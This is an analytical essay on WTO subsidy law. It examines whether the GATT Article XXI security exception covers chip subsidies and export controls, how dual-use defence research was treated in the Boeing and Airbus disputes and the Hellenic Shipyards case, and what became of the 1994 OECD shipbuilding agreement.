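The United States put the opposite case in the dispute over its clean-energy credits (DS623), where it sought to use the public morals exception against a subsidy claim. USTR's *United States Second Written Submission* (2025) argued that several provisions tie the SCM Agreement to the GATT and its general exceptions, and that the negotiating history confirms the link. Such ties do exist. The definition of a subsidy, for example, borrows "income or price support" from Article XVI of the GATT. The American argument on security is broader. USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2025) describes the protection of essential security as an inherent right that members did not give up by joining the WTO. If that is correct, members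 keep the right even though the SCM Agreement doesn't mention it.

Another argument starts from Article 3, which bans certain subsidies "except as provided in the Agreement on Agriculture". That agreement's preamble mentions protecting the environment, and the law professor Condon suggested that the GATT's exceptions might therefore apply to the subsidy rules. According to *More on GATT Article XX and Non-GATT Agreements* (2010), Condon himself thought the opposite conclusion more likely. Even if the argument worked for farm subsidies, it would do little to excuse chip subsidies.

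Most lawyers think that, on the text alone, the case against extending the exception is stronger, and they are probably right, but no ruling has settled the question for security. The public morals defence in DS623 failed on the facts, so it would have failed under either agreement.

Whether Article XXI applies to the SCM Agreement matters in practice because one subsidy can breach several agreements. The panel in DS623 found breaches of the GATT, the TRIMs Agreement and the SCM Agreement, as the South Centre sets out. If the United States had proved a security defence, Article XXI would have excused the GATT breach and, because the TRIMs Agreement incorporates GATT exceptions, the TRIMs breach. If Article XXI does not apply to the SCM Agreement, the SCM breach would have remained, and the United States would still have had to withdraw the subsidy.

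A security defence also would not protect the fab's exports from countervailing duties. The defence excuses a breach of the rules, but an importing country can impose these duties even when the subsidy is legal.

### What panels will review

For seventy years governments mostly avoided litigating Article XXI, and the first ruling came only in 2019. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it restricted Ukrainian goods travelling through Russia by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that only Russia could judge its own security, so the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party in the case, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said there were no legal criteria by which to decide, so the panel still could not rule on Russia's claim.

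The panel ruled that a member decides for itself what its essential security interests are and what it needs to do to protect them, provided that it acts in good faith. But a panel decides, on the evidence, whether there was a war or other emergency when the member acted. The good-faith test is lenient, since the measure only has to be a plausible way of protecting the interest, although a government may not simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The panel also defined essential interests fairly narrowly, as those that concern the basic functions of a state, such as protecting its territory and people from external threats.

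Russia won. The panel relied on UN General Assembly resolutions about the conflict and on other countries' sanctions against Russia, and considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency.

At least one government has failed the plausibility test. In 2020 a panel applied the identical exception in the intellectual property agreement to Saudi Arabia, which had cut its ties with Qatar. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, and it excused measures that made it hard for Qataris to hire Saudi lawyers because these fitted a policy of avoiding contact with Qatar. But it did not excuse Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating Qatari sports coverage. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, reads the ruling as a sign that panels may examine the link between a measure and the security interest more strictly. A chip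 subsidy should pass this part of the test fairly easily, since a domestic chip supply plainly has some connection with defence.

The definition of an emergency is the bigger obstacle. The Russia panel included armed conflict, "latent armed conflict", and heightened tension or crisis, but excluded ordinary political and economic disputes. In December 2022 panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that President Trump had imposed in 2018. The United States argued that worldwide excess capacity in both metals was weakening industries that its armed forces needed. In China's case the panel held that an emergency must be at least comparable to a war in its effect on international relations, and that excess capacity did not meet that standard.

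Later that month, another panel considered an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labeled "China". The United States defended the rule by citing the suppression of democracy in Hong Kong. The panel said a national security defense required a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between the states concerned, but found that the United States and Hong Kong still had extensive dealings.

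The steel ruling makes many chip subsidies harder to defend on security grounds, because governments justify them as a response to Chinese overcapacity. It also limits how far a government can rely on its own security findings. The Commerce Department had formally concluded that metal imports threatened national security, but under an American statute that treats economic welfare as part of national security. The panel gave that conclusion little weight in deciding whether an emergency existed.

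In 2023 a different panel, hearing an American complaint about China's retaliation, did rely on the Commerce Department's findings. Kim considers the two approaches irreconcilable, but the panels were answering different questions. The 2023 panel had to decide whether the tariffs were security measures or ordinary protection for an industry, so the department's reasons were good evidence. Similarly, a legislative record full of references to defence could prove that a chip subsidy had a security motive, but not that an emergency existed.

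### The American reply

The United States says the panels misread the phrase "which it considers necessary". In its view, the phrase governs everything that follows it in the sentence, including the words about war and emergency, so a member also decides for itself whether an emergency exists. The panel on China's steel complaint thought this argument showed the limits of a purely grammatical reading. The panel in the Hong Kong case held that "considers" applies only to "necessary".

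The panels seem to have the stronger argument. If a member could decide for itself whether it was at war or was dealing with arms, the negotiators would have had little reason to list separate circumstances. Kho and colleagues, in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, also find the American position unsupported by the text or its context. Pinchis-Paulsen, in *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security*, found reason in internal American records from the 1940s to doubt that the negotiators thought the exception was entirely self-judging. Some of them feared that other countries would abuse a broad version.

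The United States has not changed its position. It appealed the 2022 rulings, so WTO members never adopted them. Of these reports, only the one on Russia has formal force. In DS623, the United States told the panel to do no more than record that Washington had invoked its security interests. China later dropped its claim about the "foreign entities of concern" rule for electric-car credits.

### Can a chip sold to anyone qualify?

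Clause (b)(ii) applies in peacetime, so a government relying on it would not have to argue about whether an emergency exists. It covers arms, ammunition and "implements of war", as well as trade in any other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".

Ikeda's *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)* (2021) would treat a chip designed for a weapon as an implement of war. A powerful chip not designed specifically for military use would count only if the government checked that it was going to a military customer. Svetlicinii and Su do not find this distinction in the article's text, though they agree that general-purpose chips can fall under its wording on military supply.

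An exchange from the 1947 negotiations suggests that there can be several steps between the chip and the army, as long as the purpose of the trade is to supply the military. An Australian delegate asked about iron ore that would go first to an ordinary smelter and finally to a foreign army. The American delegate answered that the clause covered the ore if the exporting country was satisfied that the purpose of the transaction was to supply a military establishment, "immediately or ultimately".

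Svetlicinii and Su derive from this what they call a purpose test. The government must show that the trade was meant to supply a military, and that it had grounds to believe so when it acted. On this reading, a chip available to any buyer does not qualify merely because an air force might buy it. The devices that BAE Systems makes for F-15 and F-35 jets would qualify easily. A microcontroller that a distributor sells to carmakers, toy companies and a few missile makers would qualify only if the government could identify the military sales.

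The term "military establishment" doesn't clearly cover factories that make war materials only part of the time. In 1947 it was the American name for the body that became the Department of Defense. That body included a munitions board and a research board, so the term means more than soldiers in the field. But the Australian delegate doubted that it would cover a part-time war factory, and nobody seems to have contradicted him.

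A subsidy raises another problem because the clause covers "traffic", for which the French and Spanish texts use their ordinary words for trade. A government could reasonably argue that support for a defence-only chip line relates to trade that supplies its armed forces. The wording does not limit the clause to foreign armies, and the American drafters wanted to protect their own wartime supplies as well as deny goods to enemies. The same argument is weak for a fab that sells mainly to phone companies.

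A government may find it easier to prove a security purpose than the purpose test suggests. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export controls under the GATT, complaining that practically everything could have some military value. The United States said it examined each export application, including the stated use and the buyer. In one case, the exporter declared that ball bearings were for farm machinery, but American experts concluded from their size and precision that they were for aircraft or other military equipment. The United States refused to name the goods it considered most strategic, citing the right to secrecy in clause (a). The other GATT members rejected the complaint.

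A panel today would face the same difficulty. In the 2019 case, Russia gave the panel only a hypothetical description of the emergency and said it could not disclose more. Canada argued that the burden of proof was "low but not non-existent", and the EU wanted governments at least to explain why they could not share information. Svetlicinii and Su worry that panels will end up accepting evidence that a product *could* have a military use. Nearly every advanced chip would then pass, and the purpose test would have little effect.

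### China's complaint about chip export controls

DS615 is the obvious case to settle this question. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment, including some goods that other countries make with American technology. That December, China requested consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute. China argues that the United States treats it worse than other WTO members and restricts exports in ways the GATT forbids. It also says that many of the controlled goods are civilian, and that the real aim is to preserve an American technological lead. By China's count, the US control list has about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements.

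The United States replied in January 2023 that these were political matters the WTO could not review. China has since amended its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. The dispute had not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote in 2026.

China could have asked for a panel after 60 days of failed consultations, so the delay looks deliberate. One likely reason is that the United States would appeal any defeat to an Appellate Body with no members. Another may be that China could one day want a generous reading of Article XXI to defend its own export controls, including those on gallium.

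On the merits, Jaffe considers the case surprisingly close, both on whether the controls breach the GATT and on whether security excuses them. Svetlicinii and Su propose applying the purpose test in two stages. When a government puts a product on its control list, it should only have to show a possible military use, which would be easy for chips that can help design nuclear weapons or hypersonic missiles. The American defence is weaker at the second stage, where a government refusing a licence should have reason to think that the particular shipment is likely to supply a military establishment.

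Refusals based on the United States' list of foreign military users should pass a panel's review. But China says the rules also require licences for sales to any company with headquarters in China, and that officials usually start from a presumption of denial. A panel might find that such a broad presumption replaces the inquiry into purpose that the United States said it made in 1949. The United States would presumably answer that it can't trust a Chinese buyer's statement about the final use, and the panel would then have to decide how much suspicion justifies a refusal.

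### Would the exception save a general chip subsidy?

Kim expects an Article XXI defense of the CHIPS Act to fail because the United States and China are not at war, still trade, and have not broken off diplomatic relations. Kim thinks the opening words of clause (b) would be easier to satisfy, since Congress and the administration cited security from the start and barred recipients from expanding chip production in China.

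Galbraith and Wu (2026), in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, sound more hopeful for governments. They think the defeat of the public morals defence may push states towards Article XXI, where panels show more deference. But that deference covers a state's choice of interests and measures, not whether an emergency exists, which is where Kim expects the CHIPS Act to lose.

Kim's prediction is not quite certain. The Russia panel's definition included latent conflict and heightened tension, and Kim lists evidence of both, including military threats over Taiwan and a Chinese spy balloon over American territory. A panel that preferred that definition to the stricter 2022 definitions could find an emergency, but it would have to explain why relations between two countries that trade so much were close to a breakdown.

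The best argument for a more deferential approach is that a fab takes years to build, so a government that waits for a war before paying for one will get its chips too late. The United States told WTO members in January 2023 that sovereign nations have to "anticipate – not react to" security threats. Kim adds that the panels' model of a quarrel between states doesn't fit well with the chip shortage that began in 2020, which no government had caused on purpose. Kim also criticises the panels for thin reasoning. The panel in the Russia case applied its test to the facts in a single paragraph.

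These criticisms of the exception are fair as policy but weaker as a reading of the treaty. In 1947 Australia proposed an exception for conserving natural resources that a member considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The American delegate objected that this could perhaps justify restricting almost anything, and the Canadian delegate agreed. The negotiators instead added the words "directly or indirectly" to the military-supply clause. Building a fab as insurance against a future blockade of Taiwan is the kind of long-term security plan that Australia's wording described.

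Complete deference would also leave the subsidy rules with little force in this industry, because almost any fab has some military value. Governments fund most chip programmes for jobs, regional development and market share as well as defence, and could cite whichever purpose was legally useful. Under the existing rulings, Article XXI probably doesn't excuse a general chip subsidy. A subsidy limited to chips for the armed forces has a good chance of being excused under clause (b)(ii), at least against a claim under the GATT.

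WTO members could change the text. Their talks on reforming the organisation culminated in a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Naidu sees a contradiction between some members' demands in those talks for stricter rules on other countries' subsidies and those members' own conduct. Galbraith and Wu suggest that governments could renegotiate the rules, make agreements among smaller groups, or write new exceptions for strategic competition. To write a new exception, governments would at least have to specify which industries and threats it covers. Getting all members to agree on that list would be difficult, since each would want its own industries on it.

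The United States suggested another approach in the steel disputes. A member hurt by a security measure could claim that it had lost a benefit it negotiated, which doesn't require proving a breach. The panel could then assess the damage without judging the security motive, and the responding government could keep its measure but would be expected to offer compensation. The SCM Agreement already recognises this kind of harm from subsidies. For chips, though, the complainant would have to show which tariff concession the subsidy had undermined, and many countries already charge no duty on chips.

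## How do the rules treat a plant or laboratory that serves both civil and military customers?

The SCM Agreement has no separate rule for government defence spending. If an air force pays a company for research, and the company uses the results to build cheaper airliners, a country with a rival airliner maker can challenge the payment as it could any grant. That country has to show that the payment was a financial contribution and that the civil business got a benefit, both of which depend on what the government was paying for.

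Suppose an air force buys $100 million worth of radar chips. If it pays $100 million, there is no subsidy, because under Article 14(d) a government's purchase of goods confers a benefit only when the price is more than adequate. If it pays $120 million, the benefit is $20 million. The right price is hard to find for a part that only one government buys. Even a fairly priced order can help the civil business by keeping machines busy and spreading fixed costs over more chips, but that help isn't a subsidy under the agreement.

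Research contracts are harder to judge because the government can pay a fair price for the work and still leave the company with the most valuable result. A chipmaker that develops radiation-resistant circuits under a government contract may keep the patents and use the technology in chips for commercial satellites.

A government can also pay for things a plant uses for all its customers, such as a clean room or a power supply. Such a payment is almost certainly a financial contribution, so the dispute is over how much of it lowers the cost of civil goods.

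### The 1992 aircraft agreement

The United States and the European Community first tried to settle these questions for large airliners in a 1992 agreement. Until then, European governments had paid as much as 75% to 100% of the cost of developing new Airbus models, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). American manufacturers got much of their help indirectly, through research for NASA and the Pentagon. The agreement capped both kinds of support.

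Direct support could cover up to 33% of the cost of developing a new aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, the company had to repay it within 17 years, with interest at no less than the government's own borrowing rate on 25% of the cost and one percentage point more on the remaining 8%. An airliner that cost $12 billion to develop could therefore receive about $4 billion in loans. The agreement banned new direct support for production.

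The yearly benefit from indirect support was capped at 3% of the civil aircraft industry's turnover, or 4% of any one company's. A company selling $30 billion of airliners a year could therefore receive up to $1.2 billion. Hansard (1993) records a British minister confirming to Parliament that the cap applied even to support originally meant for military projects. Benefit meant any identifiable reduction in the cost of civil aircraft, so nobody had to decide whether a defence contract was a purchase or a grant.

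But someone had to identify the reduction in cost, and FlightGlobal blames the agreement's failure on its vague definition of indirect support and its lack of an enforcement mechanism. Direct support was also hard to check, because European governments had listed their earlier commitments to Airbus without the interest rates or royalty payments. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *U.S.-EC Aircraft Agreement* (1993) that this left no baseline for judging compliance.

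The United States ended the agreement in 2004, hoping to limit government financing for the Airbus A350. Each side then took the other to the WTO.

### Who keeps the results of research?

The American complaint (DS316) was mainly about "launch aid", government loans that Airbus repaid out of sales of the new model. If the model sold badly, the governments bore part of the loss. In 2011 the Appellate Body agreed that these loans were subsidies and had caused Boeing to lose sales.

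The EU's complaint (DS353) is the more useful for dual-use industries. Hillman and Reynolds (2020), in *Article 21.5 DSU Appellate Body Report United States—Measures Affecting Trade*, follow three types of research contract through the case. Boeing kept the patents under all three, and the government got a free licence for its own purposes, but the contracts differed in who could use the data.

| Contract | What the government provided | Rights to the data | Result |
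|---|---|---|---|
| NASA research contracts | Payments, and use of NASA's facilities and staff | Usually open to both; in some programmes, Boeing alone could exploit the data for five years | Subsidy |
| Defense Department "assistance instruments" | Part of the cost of joint research | Boeing could negotiate a period of exclusive use | Subsidy |
| Defense Department procurement contracts | Boeing's costs plus a fee, for military research | Unlimited rights for the department | Never decided |

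The original panel asked who mainly benefited from the research. It reasoned that if the government did, the government was buying a service. Because Article 1 of the SCM Agreement mentions purchases of goods but not of services, the panel concluded that such a contract could not be a subsidy. Under this test, only the procurement contracts counted as purchases of services.

The Appellate Body rejected the test in 2012. It compared the NASA contracts and the assistance instruments to joint ventures, in which the government put in money and equipment much as an investor buys shares. It therefore treated them as financial contributions, and it found that they conferred a benefit because the government had accepted a smaller share of the rights than a private partner would have demanded. Hillman and Reynolds report that two other scholars, Neven and Sykes, thought the Appellate Body was too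 quick to find a "direct transfer of funds" in contracts that partly provided laboratories and staff.

The panel put the subsidies to Boeing at no less than $5.3 billion between 1989 and 2006. NASA's research accounted for about $2.6 billion, a figure Boeing acknowledged in a statement quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *WTO Rules in Subsidies Case Dealing with Boeing*. The technology from that research helped Boeing launch the 787 sooner, which reduced Airbus's sales.

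The procurement contracts came up again when the EU argued that the United States had not complied. The United States said that fewer than one in 100 of the contracts led to a patentable invention of potential use, and that export controls kept Boeing from using military technology in airliners. The EU produced patents that mentioned large civil aircraft and three examples of civil use. The second panel found that Boeing had received only adequate pay for its work. The Appellate Body found that the panel had given too much weight to the department's military intentions and too little to what became of the technology, but it lacked the facts to decide the matter itself. This round took almost six and a half years, and the question is still open.

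Hillman and Reynolds offer some evidence that technology spread from Boeing's military work to its civilian work. Between 2002 and 2011, Boeing's patent applications cited military or mixed-use patents 172 times, and 128 of those citations (74%) were in civilian applications. However, military and mixed-use patents made up only about 1.2% of Boeing's own filings. Citations also show only that an idea spread, not how much money it saved on an airliner, which is the figure a subsidy case needs.

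The practical lesson for a government seems to be to take more of the rights to the inventions it funds. After losing, the United States tried this by giving itself a free licence to use the NASA and assistance inventions commercially. The EU pointed out that the US government doesn't build airliners, and the second panel held that the change did not withdraw the subsidy.

### Retaliation and the truce

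WTO arbitrators let the United States retaliate against $7.5 billion of European goods a year and let the EU retaliate against $4.0 billion of American goods. The tariffs were 15% on aircraft and 25% on other products. According to EUbusiness, American importers paid about $2.2 billion in tariffs before the truce, and European importers paid $1.1 billion.

The EU's $4.0 billion award had nothing to do with defence research. According to the American account that Third World Network quotes, the only breach remaining by 2019 was a Washington State tax break worth about $100 million a year. The award could be 40 times as large as the tax break because the arbitrator based it on the aircraft sales Airbus had lost, not the money Boeing had received.

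In June 2021 the EU and the United States suspended the tariffs for five years and declared that any financing for large civil aircraft should be on market terms. That period ended in July 2026, and the truce has held. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1549 de la Comisión* (2026) extended the EU's suspension from 11 July with no end date. The Commission noted that the United States had not brought its tariffs back, and it can still review the decision if trade relations change.

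A dual-use loan is already straining the truce. On 29 June 2026 the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, committed €3 billion to Airbus for research that EIB (2026) describes as covering both commercial and defence aviation. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said on 26 October that his office still had no details and that the loan might violate the 2021 deal (Rogelberg 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). The European Commission answers that Airbus will pay interest on market terms and repay the loan in full (iG 2026, *O que está por trás do acirramento da disputa*). A vice-president of the bank said in mid-November that he knew of no complaint or formal step by the United States (TASR, *Mora*).

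If the Commission is right about the interest rate, there is no subsidy, no matter how much of the research is military. But an outsider would need to know the rate to check this, and the American auditors lacked that kind of information in 1993.

### Article 346 and Hellenic Shipyards

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of, or trade in, arms and war material. State aid to a weapons plant can therefore escape the Commission's control. Unlike the GATT's security exception, Article 346 forbids measures that harm competition in products not specifically for military use. The goods it covers are on a 1958 list that includes military electronics. A chip designed for a missile could qualify, but a microcontroller sold from a catalogue is unlikely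 to.

The lack of separate civil and military accounts decided the case of Hellenic Shipyards, a yard near Athens that worked for the Greek navy and for civil customers. Without them, money paid to the yard as a whole could have financed either side. In July 2008 the European Commission found that Greece had illegally subsidised the civil work and ordered it to recover more than €230 million.

The Commission had to make the separation itself. It estimated that about 75% of the yard's activity was military and 25% civil, so it treated 75% of Greece's general support for the yard as falling under Article 346 and 25% as aid to the civil business. EU courts upheld the decision in 2012 and 2013.

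Recovering the money was harder because full repayment could have bankrupted the navy's supplier. In 2010 Greece and the Commission agreed that the yard would instead stop civil work for 15 years and give up its civil assets. Greece did not carry this out properly, and in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice fined it €10 million, plus about €7.3 million for every further six months of delay.

The 75/25 split is crude, because the money may not have been divided in the same proportion as the work. But it produced an answer, which 15 years of litigation over Boeing's procurement contracts did not. It also gives a company that wants a more favourable split a good reason to keep proper accounts.

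### Intel's Secure Enclave award

Secure Enclave is a US programme to expand production of advanced chips for defence and intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion for it in September 2024, separately from the $7.9 billion that Lee describes for Intel's commercial plants. The award was $3.2 billion by August 2025, when it became part of the government's purchase of Intel shares.

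The money would not be a subsidy if it only bought secure chips at a fair price. But the stated aim is to expand manufacturing, so some of it presumably pays for equipment or buildings, and Intel uses the same generation of technology to make processors for ordinary PCs. Any part that paid Intel to develop its process and let it keep the know-how would look much like the NASA contracts, and a panel would ask what a private partner would have wanted in return.

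The share purchase helps Intel's case. The government paid less than the market price for the shares, and Intel said it would still meet its Secure Enclave obligations. There seems to be nothing left to subsidise Intel's civil chips, unless the Pentagon overpays for the chips it orders.

The 1992 aircraft caps, applied to chips, would have allowed the $3.2 billion award. Spread over ten years, it comes to $320 million a year, or 0.6% of Intel's 2024 sales, well below the 4% cap. The same rules would have prohibited the $7.9 billion for commercial fabs as direct support for production. A chip agreement copied from the 1992 text would therefore give governments a strong incentive to describe factory grants as defence spending.

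### Dividing one production line

Some costs of military chips are easy to trace even when the chips share a production line with civil ones. The masks that carry the circuit pattern are specific to one product, and a company can record the hours of guards and security-cleared staff. But most of the cost of an advanced fab is in the building, the machines and the years of process development, which military and civil chips share.

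A hypothetical production line costs $2 billion a year to run and makes 200,000 wafers, of which 4,000 (2%) are military. Secure handling costs another $20 million. Without the military wafers, the line would still cost nearly $2 billion a year. The government pays $320 million a year, a commercial customer would pay $20,000 a wafer, and a small separate military line would cost $500 million a year.

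| How to value the military work | Value | Left over for the civil business |
|---|---|---|
| Only the extra cost it causes | $20 million | $300 million |
| Share of wafers, plus secure handling | $60 million | $260 million |
| Commercial price, plus secure handling | $100 million | $220 million |
| Cost of a separate military line | $500 million | Nothing |

Accountants can split the line's costs, but the subsidy ranges from zero to $300 million, or about $1,500 per civil wafer, depending on the method. Economists have no single correct way to split a shared cost. Under a test Gerald Faulhaber published in 1975, neither group of customers subsidises the other as long as each pays at least the extra cost it causes and no more than it would pay on its own. The $320 million figure passes that test.

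The commercial price is probably the best fit for WTO law, since a benefit means getting better terms than the market offers. That price is easier to find for chips than for Boeing's research, because contract manufacturers such as TSMC sell wafers to outside customers every day. But it doesn't cover priority access in a crisis, which the government may also be buying and which could be worth a great deal. In peacetime, though, the company can make civil chips on the reserved machines, using capacity that the defence budget has paid for.

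Civil production can also benefit military customers. Engineers at a fab learn to reduce defects by making large numbers of wafers, and 98% of the wafers on this line are civil. The armed forces therefore get a better process than their own orders could have paid for, and a fair account would have to credit the civil business for that benefit.

All of these calculations require the number of military wafers and the price the government paid, both of which a defence ministry may well regard as secret. In the Boeing case, the parties had to set up special procedures for confidential evidence, and the Appellate Body still lacked enough facts to rule.

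## What rules were written for civil shipbuilding, and what became of them?

Shipbuilding is a dual-use industry, since many shipyards build for both navies and commercial buyers, and governments have spent longer trying to agree on subsidy rules for it than for any other such industry. Most of the talks took place at the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies. It has had a shipbuilding group since 1963, according to *ＯＥＣＤ造船部会*, a timeline from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT). The talks led to limits on export loans that took effect, but the full treaty they produced never entered into force.

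### Why import duties miss ships

A Greek company might order a tanker from a Korean yard, register it in Liberia and use it to carry oil from Brazil to China. The tanker would call at many ports, but it may never be imported into any country. No country could then collect a countervailing duty on it to offset a subsidy, or an anti-dumping duty to offset an unfairly low price.

Yards also build to order, often one ship at a time. Investigators may therefore have only a single contract to examine and no similar ship to compare it with, whereas in a chip case they can compare thousands of sales and follow market shares from month to month. The OECD's *Agreement respecting Normal Competitive Conditions in the Commercial Shipbuilding and Repair Industry* (1994) acknowledged in its preamble that such features had made both kinds of duty impractical.

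A government can still claim serious prejudice at the WTO, since that procedure doesn't depend on imports. But it has to prove that the subsidy caused harm, a burden the 1994 Agreement was meant to remove.

### A ban without proof of harm

The European Community, Finland, Sweden, Japan, South Korea, Norway and the United States negotiated the Agreement and opened it for signature on 21 December 1994. It covered building and repairing seagoing ships of 100 gross tons or more, except military vessels and fishing boats for the builder's own fleet.

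From the start, the Agreement would have banned nearly every kind of support for shipyards, including grants, cheap loans and guarantees, debt forgiveness, tax credits and share purchases that a private investor would not have made. The ban would also have covered support given through a shipowner or supplier. If our $3 billion fab had been a shipyard, the grant would have been illegal even if no competitor had lost a sale.

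Governments could still help workers who lost their jobs when a yard closed or shrank. South Korea, Belgium, Portugal and Spain could complete restructuring programmes they had already started, and the text set amounts and deadlines for the three European ones. Aid for research was legal up to a limit that fell as the work came closer to a product:

| Stage of research | Maximum public share of the cost |
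|---|---|
| Fundamental research at universities and similar bodies | No limit |
| Basic industrial research | 50% |
| Applied research, up to a first prototype | 35% |
| Development, including pilot and demonstration projects | 25% |

Small yards could get 20 percentage points more. Projects on safety or the environment could get up to 25 points more unless two or more parties objected.

These limits were stricter than those in the lapsed Article 8 of the SCM Agreement. Governments could not exceed them, whereas aid above the Article 8 limits was only open to challenge. But the ship rules dealt clearly with pilot projects, which are a borderline case under Article 8. A government could have paid $25 million towards a $100 million pilot project.

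### Charging the shipyard

The negotiators wrote an "injurious pricing" code to replace anti-dumping duties, and it would make the yard pay instead of an importer. Suppose a yard sells a tanker abroad for $85 million, while similar tankers sell for $100 million in its home market. The buyer's government could charge the yard up to $15 million if the sale had injured its own shipbuilders. If there were no comparable home sale, investigators would compare the price with sales to a third country or, failing that, with the cost of production plus overheads and a reasonable profit. They would ignore a margin below 2%.

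A competitor had to apply within about six months of learning of the sale. It also had to show that it had bid for the contract or, if it had not been invited to bid, that it had made a real effort to win it. The foreign yard then had 180 days to pay, or it could cancel the sale.

If the yard did neither, the buyer's government could stop other ships from that yard loading or unloading in its ports. This penalty could apply to ships ordered over a period of up to four years and last up to four years after each delivery. It would have pressured the yard through its future customers, since few shipowners want a vessel that can't unload in the United States or Japan.

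The main weakness was that the buyer's country had to act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OECD Shipbuilding Agreement and Legislation in the 105th Congress* (1998), large American yards objected that American buyers made only a small share of the world's ship purchases. If a Korean yard undercut an American one for a Norwegian customer, the United States could ask Norway to impose the charge, but Norway could refuse and might not want to penalise the yard that had given its shipowner a good price.

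A subsidy dispute would go to a panel of three or five independent experts, who had 180 days to decide once they had a chair. Nobody could appeal, and the decision was binding unless all the parties agreed within 30 days to reject it. The panel had to calculate how much each yard had gained from the subsidy, and the government had to collect that sum from the yard, with interest. WTO complainants, by contrast, have mostly avoided asking for repayment since the Australian leather case. A government that refused to collect could lose trade concessions, and its yards could lose the protection of the pricing code.

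### Warships and the Jones Act

The Agreement did not cover vessels whose basic structure and abilities showed that they were meant "exclusively for military purposes". It also excluded military features added to other ships, such as a reinforced deck on a cargo ship. Governments could not use either exclusion to disguise help for commercial shipbuilding, and had to answer questions if another party suspected them of doing so.

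The security exception copied the clauses of GATT Article XXI almost word for word, with the same condition about disguised support. This settled whether a government can plead security against a subsidy rule at all, a question still open for the SCM Agreement. But the text's exclusion applied to ships, while many subsidies go to yards. It had no formula for a dry dock that serves both frigates and tankers. The European Commission later solved this kind of problem at Hellenic Shipyards with a 75/25 split.

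The Jones Act of 1920 was harder to accommodate because it reserves the transport of goods between American ports for ships built in the United States, and the Agreement banned such requirements. The United States insisted on keeping the law, and the other governments would not accept a permanent exemption without compensation. The two sides settled on an arrangement similar to a quota.

The United States estimated that its yards would deliver no more than 200,000 gross tons of these protected ships a year, and promised to report the figures. If deliveries exceeded this in the first three years, the other parties could authorise measures against the yards that had benefited, such as a charge on their bids for foreign contracts. The United States could not block the decision alone. After three years, the parties would presume that any amount of protected deliveries upset the balance of the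 deal, and the United States would have to show otherwise.

WTO rules are more lenient toward the Jones Act, because a paragraph in the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* exempts old laws of this type from much of the GATT. Under the *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994), a country using the exemption must report on deliveries every year, and it loses the exemption if it changes the law to make it less compatible with those rules.

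### How the United States blocked its own proposal

The talks began at the request of American shipbuilders. The United States had ended its own construction subsidies in 1981, and by 1989 its yards had no commercial orders for large oceangoing ships. That year their trade association asked the US government to investigate South Korea, Japan, Germany and Norway under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair foreign practices. The association dropped the request on the understanding that the government would seek an international ban on subsidies.

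By the time the Agreement was reached, many of the American shipbuilders who had sought it no longer wanted it. Navy orders had fallen, and the large yards had come to rely on Title XI, a programme of US government loan guarantees for shipowners who order from American yards. The Agreement would have made those guarantees less generous. The six largest shipbuilders left the trade association and formed their own to oppose ratification. They also argued that the restructuring exceptions were loopholes, that the text gave too little protection to the Jones Act and to ships in the military reserve, and that China could go on subsidising because it hadn't signed.

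Medium-sized yards and ship operators supported the Agreement. They believed the United States would never bring back construction subsidies, so its yards could only gain if other countries gave theirs up. They predicted that if ratification failed, foreign governments would resume subsidies and there would be no second agreement.

In Congress, some opponents of the Agreement wanted the US Defense Secretary to decide which ships counted as military. Supporters replied that the Agreement would fail if each country could choose which ships the Agreement covered. A bill to approve it listed a stronger shipbuilding base for national emergencies among its aims.

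Congress never approved the Agreement. Article 13 required every signatory to ratify it before it could take effect, so the United States, which built few merchant ships, kept the rules from applying to countries that built most of them. The Congressional Research Service noted that by August 1998 other signatories had begun to subsidise their yards again. The medium-sized yards had been right about that, and so far they have been right that no second agreement would follow. The large yards' warning about China has also held up well.

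### Two WTO rulings in 2005

With no ship agreement in force, the European Community complained to the WTO in October 2002 about South Korean support for shipyards (DS273). Part of the complaint concerned the state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea, which lent yards money while they built ships for export and guaranteed to refund foreign buyers' advance payments if a yard failed to deliver. In March 2005 a panel found that some of these loans and guarantees had been cheaper than market terms, which made them prohibited export subsidies. South Korea had 90 days to withdraw them. The Community failed to prove that the bank's rules were illegal in themselves, because the rules allowed cheap lending but did not require it.

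The larger claim was about the rescue of Daewoo and two other yards after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Creditors, some of them state-owned, had written off debts or exchanged them for shares. The Community said these rescues were subsidies that had pushed down world prices for container ships, gas carriers and some types of tanker. It lost because it couldn't show that the creditors had accepted worse terms than a commercial lender would have. A commercial lender might also agree to write off debt, because it may well recover more from a working shipyard than from a bankrupt one.

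That left only the loans and guarantees as possible causes of low prices, and the Community had not shown that these had depressed prices significantly. It therefore won only on the subsidies that required no proof of harm. This is fairly strong evidence for the approach of the 1994 Agreement, under which the Community would still have had to prove that the rescues were subsidies, but not that they caused harm.

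South Korea brought its own case (DS301) against a temporary European Community scheme that let member states pay up to 6% of a ship's contract price when a Korean yard had offered a lower price. In April 2005, three weeks after the scheme expired, a panel ruled against it because the Community had retaliated on its own for an alleged Korean breach, which WTO members must leave to the dispute procedure.

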